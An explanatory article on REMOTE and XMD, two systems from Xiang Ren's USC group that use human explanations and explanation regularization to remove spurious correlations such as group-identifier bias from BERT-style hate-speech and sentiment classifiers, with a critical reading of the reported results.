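# Xiang Ren on correcting NLP models through human explanations, from REMOTE to XMD

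## Spurious correlations and how explanations can expose them

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as "hate" and "not hate", after training on examples that people have labelled. Training favours any pattern that predicts the labels, including patterns unrelated to the task, which researchers in natural language processing (NLP) call spurious correlations. Xiang Ren's group at the University of Southern California (USC) developed a way for people to correct these patterns. A person looks at which words drove a prediction and identifies those that should not have counted, and further training adjusts the model to match. The work produced two systems, REMOTE (2021), which takes written explanations, and XMD (2023), which takes mouse clicks.

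In *XMD*, Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) took BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, and trained it further on a hate-speech dataset called HateXplain. The resulting classifier correctly labelled "All Muslims are terrorists and need to be deported from this country" as hate, but it gave the same label to the machine-generated sentence "There is a big difference between muslims and terrorists." Scores for the individual words indicated that this was because the classifier had associated "muslims" with the hate label. "Muslims" is a group identifier, a word naming a social group, and its presence does not make a sentence hateful.

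### Why an ordinary test misses the problem

The correlation between group names and hate labels begins with how people collect the data. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* that hate speech is rare in everyday text, so dataset builders search for it by keyword or go to websites where it is common. As a result, a group's name may appear mostly in attacks on that group. In *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, de Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018) scored each word in their collection by how much more strongly it was associated with hateful sentences than with other sentences. "Homosexuals" scored 5.31, level with "mud" and above "apes" and "monkey". They took the scores as a sign that their labelling was sound, which is reasonable, since hateful sentences do name their targets, but a classifier can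 also learn to use the name as a shortcut for detecting hate.

A test set from the same source will not expose the shortcut. Developers usually split one collection at random into training and test sets, so both contain the same regularities. Suppose that nine in ten training sentences with the word "muslims" are hateful. About nine in ten will be hateful in the test set too, so a classifier that labels them all as hate based on that word alone will be right about 90% of the time on those sentences.

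Out-of-distribution data, meaning data from a different dataset than the one used for training, can lack the link between group names and abuse. Newspapers often mention Muslims, gay people and black people, but almost never to abuse them. When Kennedy and colleagues ran a BERT classifier trained on social media posts over 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing group identifiers, it labelled about 22% of them as hate. But a second extremist forum might show the same link, and then the classifier would pass again.

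Even when a model clearly fails on new data, the failure doesn't show which pattern caused it. The problem also occurs outside hate speech detection, and the cause is not always a word that anyone would think to check. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a 2021 survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, describes a popular collection of newsgroup posts in which certain punctuation marks appear more often under one topic because of the posters' writing habits. Classifiers trained on the collection use the punctuation as a clue to the topic. To find such a pattern, a developer needs to see what the model's output depends on.

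### Two ways to score a word

An importance score, or attribution score, measures how much a word or phrase contributed to a prediction. Colouring each word of a sentence by its score produces a heat-map that a person can read at a glance. REMOTE and XMD both use integrated gradients to compute these scores, and REMOTE also uses a method called sampling and occlusion.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to repair a defect in a simpler idea. The gradient of a model's output with respect to an input measures how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly, which sounds like importance. It fails wherever the output has levelled off. Take a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for an output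 that it alone raised. Integrated gradients therefore starts from a neutral baseline input, moves in a straight line to the real one, and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output for a label, $x$ the real input, $x'$ the baseline, and $x_i$ one of the numbers that make up the input. The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the levelled-off example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Its average is ½ over a distance of 2, so the score is 1, which is full credit.

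A word enters a neural network as a list of numbers, so its score is the sum of the scores of those numbers. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all zeros, and they found that 20 to 300 points along the path usually approximate the integral well enough. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its output for the baseline. In their own trials, they found a spurious correlation in a model that sorted questions by the type of answer each calls for, where the name "charles" had become a trigger for "yes or no".

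They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable requirements. Later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gave new proofs, each based on a different set of requirements. The method also has a limitation that matters more here, which Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged from the start. It scores each input separately and does not describe how inputs act together, and in language the combination often matters most.

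Occlusion takes a more direct route: blank out a phrase and see how far the output moves. Writing $s(x)$ for the model's score for a label on sentence $x$, and $0_p$ for the padding (meaningless filler) that replaces phrase $p$, the importance of $p$ is

$$\phi(p, x) = s(x) - s(x_{-p};\,0_p)$$

The result depends heavily on the neighbouring words. In a film review containing "not interesting", blanking out "interesting" makes the sentence less negative, so occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score, although the word itself is positive. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, a paper from Ren's group, dealt with this by varying the neighbours. Their method, sampling and occlusion, uses a language model to propose other plausible words around the phrase, repeats the blanking-out test in each version of the sentence, and averages:

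$$\phi(p, x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\hat{x}_\delta \in S}\Big[s(x_{-\delta};\,\hat{x}_\delta) - s(x_{-\{\delta,p\}};\,\hat{x}_\delta;\,0_p)\Big]$$

$S$ is the set of sampled neighbourhoods, $\hat{x}_\delta$ is one of them, and $x_{-\delta}$ is the original sentence without the words the sample replaces. With no neighbours replaced, the formula reduces to plain occlusion.

As an invented example of the arithmetic, take the harmless sentence "Many muslims live here". Let $s$ be a classifier's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate", so the classifier predicts hate when $s$ is positive. The sampling step replaces one word on each side of "muslims".

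| Sentence | Score with "muslims" | Score with padding instead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many muslims live here (original) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Some muslims work here | 1.3 | −0.4 | 1.7 |
| Few muslims shop here | 1.6 | −0.3 | 1.9 |
| Most muslims vote here | 2.0 | −0.1 | 2.1 |

Plain occlusion uses the first row and gives "muslims" a score of 2.0. Sampling and occlusion averages the other three rows and gives 1.9. The scores are close, which means the word pushes the prediction toward hate whatever the surrounding words are. If the average had been near zero, the 2.0 would have reflected this particular sentence rather than a general tendency of the model.

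Jin and colleagues drew 20 samples for each phrase and replaced ten neighbouring words. They compared the scores with ratings that people had given to phrases in film reviews. For a BERT classifier, the correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.41 for plain occlusion and 0.60 for a method related to integrated gradients. That is encouraging, but agreement with people is an awkward measure of a debugging tool, because a faithful score should disagree with people when the model has learned something wrong. The sampling also takes a lot of computation, since each sample requires two runs of the model, or forty for every phrase.

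### Training on the scores

Once a person has seen a bad score, explanation regularization uses that judgment in training. Ordinary training adjusts a model's internal weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predictions depart from the correct labels. Explanation regularization adds a penalty that grows as the importance scores depart from the ones people want:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{w}\big(\phi(w) - t(w)\big)^2$$

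In this formula, $\phi(w)$ is the current score of word $w$ and $t(w)$ is its target. In REMOTE and XMD, the target is 0 for a word that should count for less and 1 for a word that should count for more. The weight $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in integrated gradients) sets how much the penalty matters relative to the labels. Squared distance is the most common choice, though others work. In the invented example, "muslims" has a score of 1.9 and a target of 0, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the word adds 0.1 × 1.9², or about 0.36, to the loss. If training brings the score down to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.025.

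This works because the scores are functions of the model's weights, so the training procedure can calculate which changes to the weights would lower the penalty, just as it does for errors in predicting labels. However, the penalty acts directly on the score, and a low score is only indirect evidence that the model has stopped relying on the word.

Other remedies reweight the training examples or add new ones, but neither approach shows developers which correlations influenced their model. Explanation regularization starts from that information, an advantage that Lee and colleagues stress.

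### From the right label to the right reason

Ren's group came to spurious correlations through its work on the cost of labelling. Ren is an associate professor and head of USC's Intelligence and Knowledge Discovery Lab, according to his USC ISI profile, *Xiang Ren*. In February 2021 he gave an online talk for the University of Illinois, *Teaching Machines through Human Explanations*. According to the abstract, people can learn to categorise documents from a handful of examples, while NLP systems typically need tens of thousands. Ren proposed collecting explanations along with labels, so that each example would teach more. He promised models that would be more reliable as well as cheaper to build, but the abstract does not mention spurious correlations.

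*Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2019), presented at ICLR 2020, describes NExT, one of the systems behind the talk. Suppose an annotator reads "Quality ingredients preparation all around, and a very fair price for NYC", marks the opinion of the price as positive, and explains that the word "price" comes directly after "fair". NExT turns this explanation into a logical rule and searches unlabelled reviews for sentences that fit. "It has delicious food with a fair price" fits exactly, so it is labelled positive. A strict search would miss "reasonable price" or "a fair enough price", so NExT also accepts near matches, scores each from 0 to 1, and gives the closer ones more influence in training. Wang and colleagues estimate that writing an explanation takes about twice as long as labelling alone, but a single explanation can label many sentences.

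In NExT, the classifier receives only a label, however rich the explanation. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced REMOTE in *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, and describe their step as a move from asking what the correct label is to asking why it is correct. For example, the classifier already correctly labels the sentence about deporting Muslims as hate, so the label gives training almost nothing to fix. More examples like it would strengthen the association between "muslims" and hate. A person who says that "muslims" is the wrong reason for the label adds information that the label doesn't contain.

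### The corpora and the F1 score

The experiments on both systems use three hate-speech datasets. The Stormfront corpus of de Gibert and colleagues contains about 9,900 hand-labelled sentences, 11% of them hateful, from posts on a white supremacist forum between 2002 and 2017. HatEval is the dataset from a 2019 research competition on detecting hate speech against immigrants and women on Twitter. The Gab Hate Corpus, which Kennedy and colleagues describe, contains 27,655 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. Its hateful label covers posts that degrade people or call for violence. Yao and colleagues note that sentences in the first two datasets are shorter and simpler than those from Gab.

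Accuracy can be misleading because hateful sentences are a minority. A program that always answered "not hate" would be right on about 88% of the Stormfront sentences labelled hate or not hate, but it would find no hate speech. Many of the experiments therefore report F1, which combines precision, the share of sentences the classifier labels as hate that are hateful, and recall, the share of hateful sentences that the classifier catches.

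$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The papers usually give F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. A simple word-counting classifier that Kennedy and colleagues trained on the Gab posts had a precision of 62.8 and a recall of 56.7, for an F1 of 59.6. The program that always answers "not hate" has a recall of zero and, by convention, an F1 of zero.

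## Turning written explanations into training signals

*A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) describes two common ways to use explanations in training: labelling more sentences by rule, as NExT does, and explanation regularization. REMOTE does both, since each explanation yields noisy labels, copied to other sentences that match its rule, and refinement advice about which scores should go up or down. REMOTE was also an early attempt to debug a large pre-trained model. Of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed in 2021, only REMOTE and one other used models such as BERT.

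### Explaining a model without its training data

REMOTE starts with a source model, which is a trained classifier, and a target domain, which is the new kind of text a developer wants to use it on. The developer has plenty of unlabelled target text but none of the source model's training data, which many methods for adapting a model to new text need. Yao and colleagues chose this setting because people often download trained models from public repositories, while privacy rules or access restrictions prevent them from getting the training data.

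An annotator labels a randomly chosen target sentence before seeing the model's prediction and heat-map, so the model's answer cannot sway the label. If the heat-map's colours look wrong, the annotator writes a compositional explanation. The explanation can name words (X is "jews", Y is "parasite"), describe them (X is a verb, Y is a positive word) and relate them to each other (X modifies Y, X is two words away from Y). It ends with the refinement advice.

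One of the paper's examples comes from film reviews. The source model labelled "They prove more distressing than attractive" as positive, and "distressing" had a low score in the heat-map. The annotator labelled the sentence negative and used X for "distressing", Y for "than" and Z for "attractive". The annotator then wrote that X is negative, Z is positive and the three words appear consecutively in that order, and advised raising the score of X.

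A parser then converts the explanation into a logical rule. Its dictionary maps 301 common expressions, such as "directly after" and "negative word", to 83 predicates, which are conditions that a program can test. "Religious" and "nationality", for instance, both map to a test for whether a word names a national, religious or political group. The program discards any rule that doesn't match the sentence being explained. The parser handled about 85% of the explanations correctly at first, and all of them after Yao and colleagues extended the dictionary. With no further changes, it parsed 92.2% of 116 new explanations correctly.

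### Strict and soft matching

The program tests each rule against the unlabelled target sentences. It looks for words that could serve as X, Y and Z, checks the relations between them, and combines the results. In the paper's example, strict matching accepts only sentences that contain the exact words "distressing" and "attractive". The appendix describes a looser version that also accepts substitutes of the same type, such as one group identifier for another.

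Soft matching extends a rule to phrases with similar meanings. BERT represents each phrase as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and the program picks the phrases whose numbers are most similar to those of the original word. The rule about "distressing" then matches "Self-flagellation is more depressing than entertaining", which receives the label "negative" and the advice to raise the score of "depressing".

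Distances between words can also be approximate. If a rule allows a distance of at most $d_{\text{ref}}$ and the actual distance $d$ is greater, the match scores

$$z = \max\left(1 - \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{d - d_{\text{ref}}}{|d_{\text{ref}}| + 1}\right)^2,\ 0\right)$$

and a distance within the limit scores 1. Suppose, in an invented example, that an annotator explains "not very funny" with a rule allowing at most one word between "not" and "funny". The phrase "not in the least amusing" has three words in the gap, so $d_{\text{ref}} = 1$, $d = 3$, and $z = 1 - \frac{1}{4}(2/2)^2 = 0.75$. Say that "amusing" scores 0.9 as a substitute for "funny". REMOTE joins two conditions with a soft version of AND:

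$$\text{AND}(z_1, z_2) = \max(z_1 + z_2 - 1,\ 0)$$

This gives 0.75 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.65. The program accepts a match only above a confidence threshold, which was 0.6 for the film reviews, 0.55 for the model trained on HatEval and 0.7 for the one trained on Stormfront. A score of 0.65 would pass for film reviews but fail for Stormfront. Soft AND adds up the shortfalls, here 0.25 and 0.10, so the more conditions a rule has, the closer each must be to a perfect match, on average, for the rule to pass.

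The distance formula comes from *Teaching Machine Comprehension with Compositional Explanations* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which describes an earlier system built in Ren's group for answering questions about a passage. In one example, a rule allows three words and the sentence has five, which scores 0.94. The excess is two words, as in "not in the least amusing", but the penalty is smaller because the limit was wider. NExT had used a cruder method, giving one fixed score to every distance just outside the limit.

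For the film reviews, 29 explanations strictly matched 1,308 sentences, and 94% of the resulting labels were correct. Accuracy was lower for hate speech. The 34 explanations written for the HatEval model strictly matched 329 Gab posts, with 75% of the labels correct, and the 40 written for the Stormfront model matched 237, with 72% correct. Soft matching found more sentences in every case but made more mistakes. Yao and colleagues therefore took the labels from strict matches and the refinement advice from soft ones. Using soft matches for the advice gave better results than using strict ones on all three dataset pairs, although the gain for film reviews was only 0.1 points of F1.

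### Scores for pairs of words

Some patterns involve two words together. "Parasite" is harmless in a biology lesson and hateful when applied to a group of people, so neither the word nor the group's name should signal hate alone. REMOTE handles this with an interaction score, which measures how much the importance of phrase $p$ changes when the program masks phrase $q$:

$$\psi(p, q, x) = \phi(p, x) - \phi_{-q}(p, x)$$

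$\phi(p, x)$ is the importance score as before, and $\phi_{-q}(p, x)$ is the same score with $q$ masked. If "parasites" scores 0.5 toward hate beside a group's name and 0.3 when the name is masked, the interaction is 0.2.

The full training loss combines the noisy labels with penalties on both kinds of score:

$$L = L' + \alpha\,(L_{\text{attr}} + L_{\text{inter}})$$

$$L_{\text{attr}} = \sum_c \sum_p \big(\phi^c(p, x) - t^c_p\big)^2 \qquad L_{\text{inter}} = \sum_c \sum_{\{p,q\}} \big(\psi^c(p, q, x) - \tau^c_{p,q}\big)^2$$

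$L'$ is the ordinary classification loss on the noisy labels, and $c$ runs over the possible labels. The targets $t$ and $\tau$ are again 0 or 1, depending on the advice. Suppose the advice is to lower the group name's score, now 1.9, and raise the interaction score, now 0.2. For the "hate" label alone, the penalties are 1.9² = 3.61 and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. With $\alpha = 0.01$, they add about 0.04 to the loss.

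The program calculates scores only for phrases that have a target, which reduces computation. One training iteration took about 50 seconds with the penalties and 30 without. The advice was usually simple. Of the 370 soft matches for the HatEval model, 291 had a target for just one phrase or one pair.

### Results with the same annotation time

Three computer science graduate students wrote the explanations and checked one another's work, reaching full agreement more than 90% of the time. For hate speech, they took an average of 12 seconds to label a post, 5 seconds to inspect its heat-map and 25 seconds to write an explanation. They spent 80 minutes on the HatEval model and 94 minutes on the Stormfront model, both with Gab as the target domain, and found something to explain in about one post in seven. They spent 15 minutes on a model trained on Amazon music reviews, with SST-2, a standard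 collection of film-review sentences, as the target.

Yao and colleagues compared REMOTE with three methods that were given the same time to collect only labels, which yielded 394, 464 and 204 correctly labelled sentences respectively. Fine-tuning continues training on those sentences. L2 regularization also penalises changes to the model's weights, and distillation penalises changes to its predictions. The last row of the table shows fine-tuning on the entire labelled target training set. The figures are F1 scores on the target domain for BERT-Large, averaged over three runs.

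| Method | HatEval to Gab | Stormfront to Gab | Amazon to SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 31.4 | 41.9 | 87.7 |
| Fine-tuning, same time | 40.7 | 45.0 | 88.5 |
| L2 regularization, same time | 41.8 | 45.3 | 88.9 |
| Distillation, same time | 43.3 | 48.8 | 89.4 |
| REMOTE, regularization alone | 37.5 | 45.7 | 89.4 |
| REMOTE, with noisy labels | 46.1 | 52.2 | 90.3 |
| Fine-tuning, all labels | 52.5 | 53.8 | 94.4 |

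REMOTE with noisy labels had the best score for the annotation time spent on all three dataset pairs. When transferring from Stormfront to Gab, it came within 1.6 points of a model trained on all 22,132 labelled posts, which would take about 74 hours to label at 12 seconds each. The advantage on film reviews was small, partly because the source model was already good.

The same pattern held for RoBERTa-Base, a variant of BERT. Across both models, 13 of the 18 comparisons with the time-matched methods were statistically significant. The exceptions were four of the six film-review comparisons and the comparison with distillation for BERT-Large on HatEval to Gab. However, the three runs differed only in the random order of the training data, so they do not show how much the result would change if different people wrote the explanations.

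Adapting a model to Gab could also make it worse on the dataset it was originally trained on. BERT-Large's F1 on Stormfront fell from 59.5 to 49.0 after REMOTE, a loss about as large as its gain on Gab. The drop is probably not specific to explanations, since fine-tuning on the time-matched labels lowered the score to 49.6 and training on all the Gab labels lowered it to 46.0. With regularization alone, the score was 56.4. RoBERTa-Base lost nothing on Stormfront, and BERT-Large lost only 1.7 points on HatEval.

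### Labels and refinement advice compared

Most of the F1 gain comes from the noisy labels. For BERT-Base, a smaller BERT model, Yao and colleagues tested the strict labels without any refinement advice:

| BERT-Base, target F1 | HatEval to Gab | Stormfront to Gab | Amazon to SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 29.5 | 42.1 | 83.5 |
| Regularization alone | 39.9 | 45.7 | 85.3 |
| Noisy labels alone | 45.1 | 49.0 | 86.0 |
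| Both | 46.6 | 51.1 | 87.3 |

Adding the advice to the labels raised scores by 1.3 to 2.1 points. On the first pair, L2 regularization and distillation did nearly as well with the same labels, both reaching 46.3.

The labels helped so much partly because the rules found hateful posts. The paper gives a ratio of roughly ten harmless posts to each hateful one, so a random sample of 394 Gab posts should contain about 36 hateful ones. The 329 strict matches for the HatEval model, at 75% precision, contained about 247. REMOTE combined these with 1,400 random posts that it treated as harmless, as most would have been. The labels did help more than random labelling, but any efficient way of finding hateful posts could produce much of the same gain, even without correcting the model's reasons.

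The case for refinement advice rests more on fairness. The paper measures this with the false positive rate difference (FPRD), which Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, introduced together with a test set of 77,000 artificial sentences. They inserted group identifiers into templates such as "I am a ⟨identity⟩ person, ask me anything", which is harmless, and "I hate all ⟨identity⟩", which is not. A fair classifier should make false accusations equally often whichever group the sentence names. If $\text{FPR}$ is the share of all harmless sentences that the classifier labels as hate, and $\text{FPR}_t$ is the share among those containing identifier $t$, then

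$$\text{FPRD} = \sum_t |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t|$$

Suppose three equally common identifiers have false positive rates of 40%, 15% and 5%. The overall rate is 20%, so the FPRD is 20 + 5 + 15 = 40. A lower FPRD is fairer, but a classifier that labels every sentence the same way gets the best possible score, zero, so FPRD means little without F1.

The next table gives the FPRD for the four kinds of model in the hate-speech experiments, all with Gab as the target. BiLSTM is an older type of network without BERT's pre-training.

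| Model and source data | Source model | Regularization alone | With noisy labels | All labels, no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large, HatEval | 124.3 | 55.5 | 15.3 | 98.0 |
| BERT-Large, Stormfront | 17.1 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 142.3 |
| RoBERTa-Base, HatEval | 61.6 | 15.9 | 97.8 | 263.2 |
| RoBERTa-Base, Stormfront | 43.8 | 36.7 | 77.5 | 294.0 |
| BERT-Base, HatEval | 115.6 | 56.2 | 49.0 | 333.3 |
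| BERT-Base, Stormfront | 16.0 | 12.6 | 34.6 | 115.0 |
| BiLSTM, HatEval | 115.2 | 69.3 | 7.4 | 124.2 |
| BiLSTM, Stormfront | 157.2 | 18.6 | 65.2 | 323.3 |

Regularization alone lowered the FPRD in all eight comparisons. Training on every correct label raised it in seven, which supports the idea that labels alone do not teach a model the right reasons. The full REMOTE method, which adds noisy labels, had the best F1 but improved fairness less consistently. Its FPRD was higher than the source model's in three of the eight cases, including both for RoBERTa-Base.

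The individual FPRD figures also need caution, because the paper doesn't report how much they varied between runs. When Yao and colleagues took the noisy labels from soft instead of strict matches, RoBERTa-Base's F1 on Gab changed by less than a point, but its FPRD fell from 97.8 to 8.6 with HatEval as the source and from 77.5 to 19.2 with Stormfront. Such large differences from a modest change in the labels suggest that the measure is unstable. FPRD also depended on the importance score. For BERT-Base on HatEval to Gab, the full method gave an FPRD of 49.0 with sampling and occlusion, but 129.5 with integrated gradients, which was worse than the source model. On Stormfront to Gab, integrated gradients gave the better result, 12.8 compared with 34.6 for sampling and occlusion.

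Using interaction scores also gave mixed results. In the BERT-Base experiments without noisy labels, adding them to the ordinary importance scores raised F1 by 3.1 points for HatEval and 1.1 for Stormfront, though the HatEval gain was smaller than the variation between runs. But adding them also raised FPRD on both datasets. Regularizing interactions alone raised the HatEval model's FPRD from 115.6 to 170.7.

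The main hate-speech experiments used only explanations of posts that the annotators had labelled hateful. This excludes the most obvious kind of correction, in which a person tells the model that "muslims" should not count after it flags a harmless sentence about Muslims. When Yao and colleagues used only explanations of harmless posts, the HatEval model's FPRD rose to 175.3, although the Stormfront model's fell from 16.0 to 9.0. They attribute their choice of hateful posts to the different proportions of hate speech in the source and target data, but this does not explain why corrections on harmless posts made the HatEval model less fair.

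### What the annotation time leaves out

The 80 and 94 minutes do not cover all the human work behind the results. Yao and colleagues also used a labelled development set from the target domain to choose the matching thresholds, the learning rate, the penalty strength and when to stop training. For Gab, this set had 2,766 posts, which would take about nine hours to label at 12 seconds each. The competing methods were tuned on the same set, so the comparison is still fair, but a developer with only unlabelled text could not repeat the procedure as described.

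REMOTE also needs someone to write good explanations. The paper suggests that lay people could use the heat-maps, but all its annotators were computer science students. It warns that people could inject malicious explanations to bias a model, and recommends that annotators agree on each explanation before anyone uses it. A bad rule could do more damage than a bad label because the program applies it to many sentences.

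Matching relied on existing lists of positive and negative words, group identifiers and hateful terms, as well as the parser's dictionary. Such lists exist for hate speech and sentiment in English, but a new task might need new ones. Later methods avoided some of this work. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022) describes models that take a written correction directly, such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) asked 26 non-experts to describe an image classifier's mistakes in a short phrase. A model that compares images with text found the images that matched the phrase, and retraining the classifier with the examples reweighted raised accuracy on the groups of images it handled worst by 17.1% on average.

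*UNMASK* (2026) also uses executable rules, but a language model writes them. The model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes patterns that may be spurious, each with a description and a true-or-false test that a program can run on any sentence.

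## Correcting a model by clicking on words

REMOTE depends on people who can write explanations that its parser can handle. In XMD, the user instead clicks on a word and chooses whether it should count for more or less. Lee and colleagues at USC and Sony built XMD because most earlier debugging tools were prototypes that handled only part of the debugging process. They describe it as the first open-source system to cover the whole process, from scoring the words to delivering a corrected model.

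### From scores to clicks

The user supplies a trained classifier and its training data. The classifier must be in the format used by Hugging Face, a company whose tools developers use to share models. XMD runs the classifier on the training sentences and scores each word with a gradient-based method such as integrated gradients. The scores are for the label the classifier predicted, even if that label is wrong.

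XMD presents the scores in two views. One of them, the instance explanation, covers a single sentence. The upper half of the screen shows the sentence with its correct label, and the lower half shows its heat map with the model's prediction. Clicking on a word opens a menu with "add", "remove" and "reset". "Add" means the word should count for more toward the correct label, "remove" means it should count for less, and "reset" cancels an earlier choice.

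A task explanation covers the whole dataset. It ranks words by their average score over all the sentences that contain them, and clicking on a word brings up those sentences. In the paper's hate-speech example, "muslims" ranks first, followed by "terrorists", "black", "slave" and "criminals". A user can find a suspicious word without first coming across a sentence that contains it. The average can hide some problems, though, because a word that causes errors in a few sentences but has little effect in the rest will rank low.

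After the last click, XMD retrains the classifier, and the user can download the new version. Lee and colleagues say the update happens in real time, but they do not report how long the retraining takes.

### Why instance explanations leave out mistakes

Instance explanations show only sentences that the model classified correctly. The user judges which words support the correct label, while the scores measure support for the predicted label. If the two labels differed, a click could do the opposite of what the user intended.

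The model wrongly labelled "There is a big difference between muslims and terrorists" as hate. A user might click "add" on "difference", because the word is a good reason to call the sentence harmless. But the score on the screen measures how far "difference" pushes the model toward the hate label, so raising it would train the model to treat the word as a sign of hate speech.

The drawback is that instance explanations omit the false alarms, where the shortcut is easiest to see. To act on false alarms, the user needs the task explanations, which include sentences the model got wrong. In task explanations, "remove" means that the word is irrelevant to every label, so XMD can set the word's target to 0 in all the sentences. "Add" would still cause problems on misclassified sentences, so XMD applies it only to correctly classified ones.

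### Differences from REMOTE

Unlike REMOTE, XMD needs the model's training data and shows users only text from it. It is therefore better suited to developers fixing their own models than to people who have downloaded someone else's. Because the training sentences already have labels, XMD has no equivalent of the noisy labels that produced most of REMOTE's gain in F1, so it is a more direct test of explanation regularization.

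XMD handles single words, so its users cannot describe combinations, such as "parasites" with a group's name, as REMOTE's users could. A task-level "remove" on "muslims" trains the model to ignore the word even where it names the target of a real attack.

### The penalty on one word

XMD's explanation penalty can use either the squared distance between a score and its target, as in REMOTE, or the absolute distance, $|\phi(w) - t(w)|$.

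In the paper's main example, "All muslims are terrorists and need to be deported from this country", "terrorists" has a score of 0.93 and "muslims" has 0.75. The user clicks "remove" on "muslims", which sets its target score to 0. In the paper's diagrams, the other words' targets are their current scores, so they add to the penalty only if retraining changes those scores.

The click affects only this sentence in an instance explanation, but in a task explanation it sets the target to 0 in every training sentence that contains "muslims". The paper's second example sentence is "muslims are not terrorists", which the classifier wrongly labels as hate.

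| Sentence | Score of "muslims" | New target | Squared penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All muslims are terrorists… | 0.75 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| muslims are not terrorists | 0.87 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

If retraining brought the first score down to 0.25, its squared penalty would fall to 0.06 and its absolute penalty to 0.25. The squared penalty pushes harder on large errors than on small ones, while the absolute penalty pushes equally hard whatever the error's size.

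### Accuracy with simulated feedback

In the accuracy experiments, Lee and colleagues used existing data instead of clicks from users. For sentiment, a set of rationales for the SST film reviews replaced clicks on instance explanations. For hate speech, they took a list of group identifiers from Kennedy and colleagues and treated every word on it as a task-level "remove".

Both sources existed before the models, so neither was made in response to a particular model's mistakes. The experiments therefore test the effect of training with good feedback, but not whether a person looking at XMD's heat-maps would find the spurious correlations and supply that feedback. The interface exists mainly so that people can do this.

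The classifier in both experiments was BigBird-Base, a BERT-like model that can process long texts. The first table gives its accuracy, in percent, after training on SST. Amazon contains product reviews, Yelp contains restaurant reviews, and Movies contains full-length film reviews.

| Penalty | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| Squared | 94.7 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 94.5 |
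| Absolute | 94.0 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 94.0 |

Five of the six out-of-distribution figures improved, and the sixth fell by 0.7 points. The absolute penalty helped on all three outside datasets. Movies had by far the largest gain, 12.5 points with the squared penalty, in good part because its starting figure was low.

Lee and colleagues give one number per setting and don't report how much it varies between runs. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) ran a closely matching experiment in *ER-TEST*. Their three runs without feedback averaged 89.8 on Movies, with a standard deviation of 6.8. XMD's 94.5 would be 4.7 points above that average. With feedback, the *ER-TEST* averages were 90.0 for the squared penalty and 95.5 for the absolute one, so the absolute penalty's gain looks more dependable.

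The hate-speech results are much weaker. Lee and colleagues trained the classifier on Stormfront and applied the penalty to the training sentences it had classified correctly, those it had misclassified, or all of them. Latent Hatred is a dataset of implicit hate speech.

| Sentences with penalty | Penalty | Stormfront | HatEval | Gab | Latent Hatred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 89.5 | 88.2 | 64.5 | 67.2 |
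| Correct | Squared | 89.2 | 90.1 | 62.3 | 67.9 |
| Correct | Absolute | 89.1 | 90.1 | 59.3 | 64.9 |
| Incorrect | Squared | 88.9 | 86.3 | 67.9 | 70.3 |
| Incorrect | Absolute | 89.3 | 88.8 | 64.2 | 67.6 |
| All | Squared | 90.0 | 88.4 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| All | Absolute | 89.7 | 86.9 | 66.5 | 70.2 |

Of the 18 out-of-distribution figures, ten rose and eight fell, for an average gain of about 0.2 points. No setting improved all three outside datasets. The interface applies a task-level "remove" to all sentences, and in the two rows that match this, three figures rose and three fell. Accuracy on Stormfront itself dropped in four of the six settings. Lee and colleagues conclude that the feedback improved performance both in and out of distribution, but this is true of only some rows in the table.

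Accuracy on HatEval and Gab moved in opposite directions in every row. Perhaps the penalty mainly changed how often the model predicted hate, which would raise accuracy on a dataset with little hate speech and lower it on one with a lot. F1 and FPRD would help test this, but the paper reports only accuracy. The starting accuracy of 89.5% on Stormfront is only slightly above the roughly 88% that always answering "not hate" would score on the full corpus.

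The paper's HatEval and Gab headings may also be swapped. In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, an untreated BigBird model trained on Stormfront scored 63.7 on HatEval and 89.4 on Gab, roughly the reverse of XMD's figures. A score near 90 is also more plausible on Gab, since few of the posts there are hateful. Correcting the headings would not change the number of gains and losses.

### The claim of "up to 18%"

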